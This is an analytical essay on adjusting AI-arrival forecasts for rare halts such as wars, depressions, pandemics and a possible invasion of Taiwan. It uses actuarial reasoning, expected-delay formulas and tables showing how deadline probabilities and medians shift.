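The forecaster applies no further discount for chip shortages and investment slumps. The trend's growth rate already includes any slowdown they caused, and she has no evidence that the period used to estimate it contained an unusual number of them. This is a default, since nobody has a good estimate of how often either happens over the long run.

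For the other events, the extra delay she should expect is

$$\text{extra delay} = H \times (\lambda_{\text{long}} - \lambda_{\text{window}}) \times D$$

where $H$ is the number of years the forecast covers, $\lambda_{\text{long}}$ is the long-run yearly rate of the event, $\lambda_{\text{window}}$ is its yearly rate in the window, and $D$ is the delay that each event causes.

Recessions show that the remaining discount can be very small. The United States has had twelve since the Second World War, so a typical 16-year window would contain two or three, and hers contains one. At the long-run rate, the next ten years would bring about 0.9 more recessions than the trend implies. The recessions of 2001 and 2008 had no visible effect on computing, so even a one-month delay per recession may be an overestimate. With that delay, the correction is less than a month.

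For pandemics like COVID-19, the correction is negative. The trend includes one in 16 years, well above the long-run rate of one in 59, so it implies about 0.46 more such pandemics per decade than she should expect. If COVID-19 delayed AI by three months, she should bring her date forward by about six weeks, not push it back to allow for "another COVID".

Actuaries often get the same result another way. They remove the catastrophe from the recent data, then add a charge for catastrophes at their full long-run rate. Either method works, but leaving COVID-19 in the trend and then adding the full long-run rate counts it twice. The Actuarial Standards Board also tells actuaries to check that both sets of data define a catastrophe in a similar way. A forecaster who compared the long-run rate of epidemics like that of 1918 with a window containing COVID-19 would be using two different definitions.

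### From missing events to years of delay

Wars, depressions and extreme epidemics need a real allowance. The window contains none, so there is nothing to subtract from their long-run rates. If a five-year halt has a 1% chance of starting each year, the extra delay over ten years is

$$10 \times (0.01 - 0) \times 5 = 0.5 \text{ years}$$

This delay is an average across possible futures, and none of them matches it. About nine in ten have no delay, and nearly all the rest have a delay of five years.

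A 1% chance of a halt is not the same as a 1% chance of a war or a depression, since some of these events would do AI little harm. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give rough figures for the difference. They think a severe war would have a 75% chance of pushing transformative AGI past their deadline, and a depression 50%. For natural pandemics, they put the chance of one like 1918's at 18% and the chance of a resulting delay past the deadline at 5%, which implies that slightly more than a quarter of such pandemics would matter. Applying these shares to the rates in the table gives

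$$0.6\% \times 0.75 + 0.25\% \times 0.28 + 0.5\% \times 0.5 \approx 0.8\% \text{ a year}$$

Using Clare's rate of two great-power wars a century instead would raise the total to about 1.8%. The shares are guesses and depend on how close AI is to the deadline when the event happens, so 1% is only a round number in a plausible range.

Rates from past wars also leave out hazards specific to the present. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could stop most production of advanced AI chips without becoming a world war. The superforecasters whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite gave a 14% chance of conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, or about 3% a year. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay by a writer who claims no expertise on China, cites a prediction market that put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 37%, which implies a yearly rate several times higher.

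People disagree even more about how long the damage would last. The essay cites one estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and another that world microprocessor output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. With a 3% yearly chance of invasion, a 20-month halt would add half a year on average to a ten-year forecast, and a 15-year halt would add four and a half years. Neither figure is a direct estimate of how long AI progress would halt, because developers would keep the chips they already had and look for better algorithms. But anyone who allows for an invasion of Taiwan has to choose a figure in that wide range.

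### The chance of missing the deadline

The expected delay doesn't tell the forecaster how far to lower her 50%. For that she needs the chance that at least one halt starts within ten years:

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

If halts are equally likely whether or not AI is on course to meet the deadline, they can prevent success in at most 9.6% of the cases where AI would otherwise have met it. They can therefore lower the 50% chance of success by at most 4.8 percentage points, to 45.2%. The reduction is not the full 9.6 points because half of the halts would occur in cases where AI was going to miss the deadline anyway.

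The actual loss is smaller if AI could have arrived early. Suppose her forecast gives AI a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next 20 years. If AI is due in year three and a five-year halt delays it, it arrives in year eight and still meets the ten-year deadline. With a single halt, only arrivals due in years six to ten can miss the deadline, and these account for 25 of her 50 percentage points. The chance that a halt starts before AI arrives rises from 5.9% for year six to 9.6% for year ten and averages 7.7%. So she loses about 7.7% of 25 points, or 1.9 points, and her 50% becomes 48.1%.

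The table repeats the calculation for other rates and delays. The last column uses this evenly spread forecast and includes the small chance of more than one halt.

| Yearly chance of a halt | Length of halt | Expected delay over ten years | Chance of at least one halt | Lowest the 50% can fall | 50% becomes, if arrival is evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2 years | 0.06 years | 3.0% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
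| 0.3% | 5 years | 0.15 years | 3.0% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.3% | 10 years | 0.3 years | 3.0% | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| 1% | 2 years | 0.2 years | 9.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 5 years | 0.5 years | 9.6% | 45.2% | 48.1% |
| 1% | 10 years | 1 year | 9.6% | 45.2% | 47.3% |
| 3% | 2 years | 0.6 years | 26.3% | 36.9% | 47.3% |
| 3% | 5 years | 1.5 years | 26.3% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| 3% | 10 years | 3 years | 26.3% | 36.9% | 42.4% |

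The possibility of a halt lowers a more precise forecast by more. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from the sixth to the fifteenth, the forecaster still gives it a 50% chance by year ten, but a five-year halt before it arrives would always delay it past year ten. If a halt has a 1% chance of starting each year, the 50% falls to 46.1%, compared with 48.1% for the less precise forecast.

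By comparison, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's factors for war, pandemics and depressions cut a forecast by about 40% over twenty years, or about 23% over ten. Their figure is higher than 9.6% mainly because they consider a war over Taiwan fairly likely, and partly because they expect AGI to arrive only shortly before the deadline. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to use substantially lower estimates of the derailment risks.

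The 9.6% limit depends on halts being independent of AI progress. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China might well attack before either government takes AGI seriously, and for reasons unrelated to AI. Independence is a fair approximation for such a war, but not for one provoked by progress towards AGI. If halts have a 2% chance of occurring each year when AI is on course to succeed, they can remove up to 18.3% of the original probability, however rare they are in other cases.

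All of these figures leave out upheavals that speed AI up, such as a government crash programme in wartime. If those are at all likely, the net loss is smaller.

### Recovery, shared causes and greater exposure

The estimates so far assume that a halt delays AI by the halt's full length, as it would if progress followed a random walk with drift. Suppose instead that after a five-year halt AI advances at twice its usual pace until it has caught up, which takes another five years. A halt that starts ten years before AI was due then causes no delay, while one that starts just before AI was due causes a delay of almost five years. The average delay across start dates in those ten years is two and a half years, so the expected delay halves to 0.25 years. With the evenly spread forecast, the 50% falls to 48.8% instead of 48.1%.

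Recovery matters more in longer forecasts. Over twenty years, the expected delay stays at 0.25 years if AI catches up in this way, but doubles to one year if it never does. I would treat full recovery as the optimistic case, because Farmer and Lafond found that a model without recovery gave better forecasts of technology costs.

Shared causes are easy to get wrong. Suppose the forecaster lists war, depression and pandemic separately and gives each a 1% yearly chance of causing a five-year halt. If they are independent, the expected delay over ten years is 1.5 years and the chance of at least one halt is 26%. But a war might bring a depression and an epidemic with it, and the influenza of 1918 did break out during the First World War. If the three always come together, the chance of any halt is only 9.6%. The expected delay then depends on whether the damage overlaps:

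| How the three hazards are related | Expected delay | Chance of at least one halt | 50% becomes, if arrival is evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5 years | 26.0% | 44.6% |
| Always together, halts overlap | 0.5 years | 9.6% | 48.1% |
| Always together, halts follow one another | 1.5 years | 9.6% | 47.3% |

The bottom row has the same expected delay as the top row but reduces the chance of meeting the deadline by less, because a halt is less likely but lasts 15 years. Shocks could also do more damage together than they would separately. The Actuarial Standards Board gives the example of a second hurricane that does more harm because of the damage left by the first, and asks actuaries to consider adjusting for such interactions.

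AI's exposure may also have grown, now that developers depend on borrowed money and scarce memory chips. If it has doubled, the effect depends on whether halts have become longer or more common. If each event now causes a ten-year halt instead of a five-year one, the expected delay rises from half a year to one year, and the 50% falls to 47.3%. If twice as many events are now severe enough to cause a five-year halt, the expected delay is also one year, but the 50% falls further, to 46.2%.

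Greater exposure also reopens the question of ordinary setbacks, because the trend includes only the damage they did in the past. The formula then needs separate delays for future and past events:

$$\text{extra delay} = H \times (\lambda_{\text{long}} D_{\text{future}} - \lambda_{\text{window}} D_{\text{window}})$$

If investment slumps are as frequent as before but each now delays progress by a year instead of a month, the forecaster should add eleven months for each slump she expects. Even if the next pandemic like COVID-19 delayed progress by six months instead of three, she should still bring her date forward by almost a month, because her window contained more such pandemics than expected for its length.

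### Why the median can hardly move

Forecasters often report a median date, and rare halts barely change it. With the evenly spread forecast, a 1% yearly chance of a five-year halt moves the median by about five months. The more precise the forecast, the smaller the shift. Suppose the forecaster is sure that AI will arrive between eight and ten years from now if nothing interrupts it, with every date in that range equally likely. The same risk then changes her forecast as follows:

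| | Without halts | With halts |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 9 years | 9 years and 1 month |
| Average arrival | 9 years | 9 years and 5 months |
| Chance of arrival within ten years | 100% | 91% |

The median is the date by which AI has arrived in half of the possible futures. About nine in ten of these futures contain no halt, so the median moves later only far enough to make up for the few early arrivals that a halt delays. The median is the same whether those arrivals come five years late or fifty. The deadline probability falls by nine points because almost every halt delays AI past the deadline.

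As a rule of thumb, the shift in the median is the probability lost at the old median date, divided by the probability that the forecast adds per year around it:

$$\text{shift in median} \approx \frac{\text{probability lost}}{\text{probability gained per year}}$$

For the evenly spread forecast, the median moves by 1.9 points divided by about 4.8 points a year, or 0.4 years. The precise forecast gains 50 points a year, so even a loss of several points moves its median by only a few weeks. A forecaster who says that war "hardly changes" her median may therefore be right, but war may still noticeably lower the probability for a deadline near that date.

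The discount for short forecasts is small by either measure, because a halt has less time to start. One forecast in *broad timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. If the probability builds up evenly, a 1% yearly chance of a five-year halt lowers the 25% to 24.7% and the 50% to 48.8%, and delays the median by about seven weeks. At 3% a year, the 50% falls only to about 46%.

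### The inputs that matter most

Doubling either the yearly rate of halts or the length of a halt doubles the expected delay. There is at least some historical evidence for the rate but almost none for the length, because no halt of several years has happened since AI development came to depend on huge data centres. Estimates of the length for Taiwan alone differ by a factor of nine.

The chance of meeting a deadline depends more on the rate of halts than on their length. In the table of rates and delays, raising the rate from 0.3% to 3% with a five-year halt lowers the evenly spread forecast by another 4.9 points, while lengthening the halt from two years to ten at a 1% rate lowers it by only 1.8. Once a halt is long enough to make AI miss the deadline, lengthening it has no further effect on that chance. A forecaster with a fixed deadline should therefore focus on how often halts happen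 and how much time she has to spare, and worry less about whether a war would delay AI by ten years or twenty.

The growth rate can easily matter more than either. Going from o3's time horizon to one-month tasks takes 3.5 years at METR's doubling time since 2019 and 1.6 years at its doubling time since 2024. Choosing between these rates moves the date by almost two years, while a 1% yearly chance of a five-year halt adds about two months to the longer forecast.
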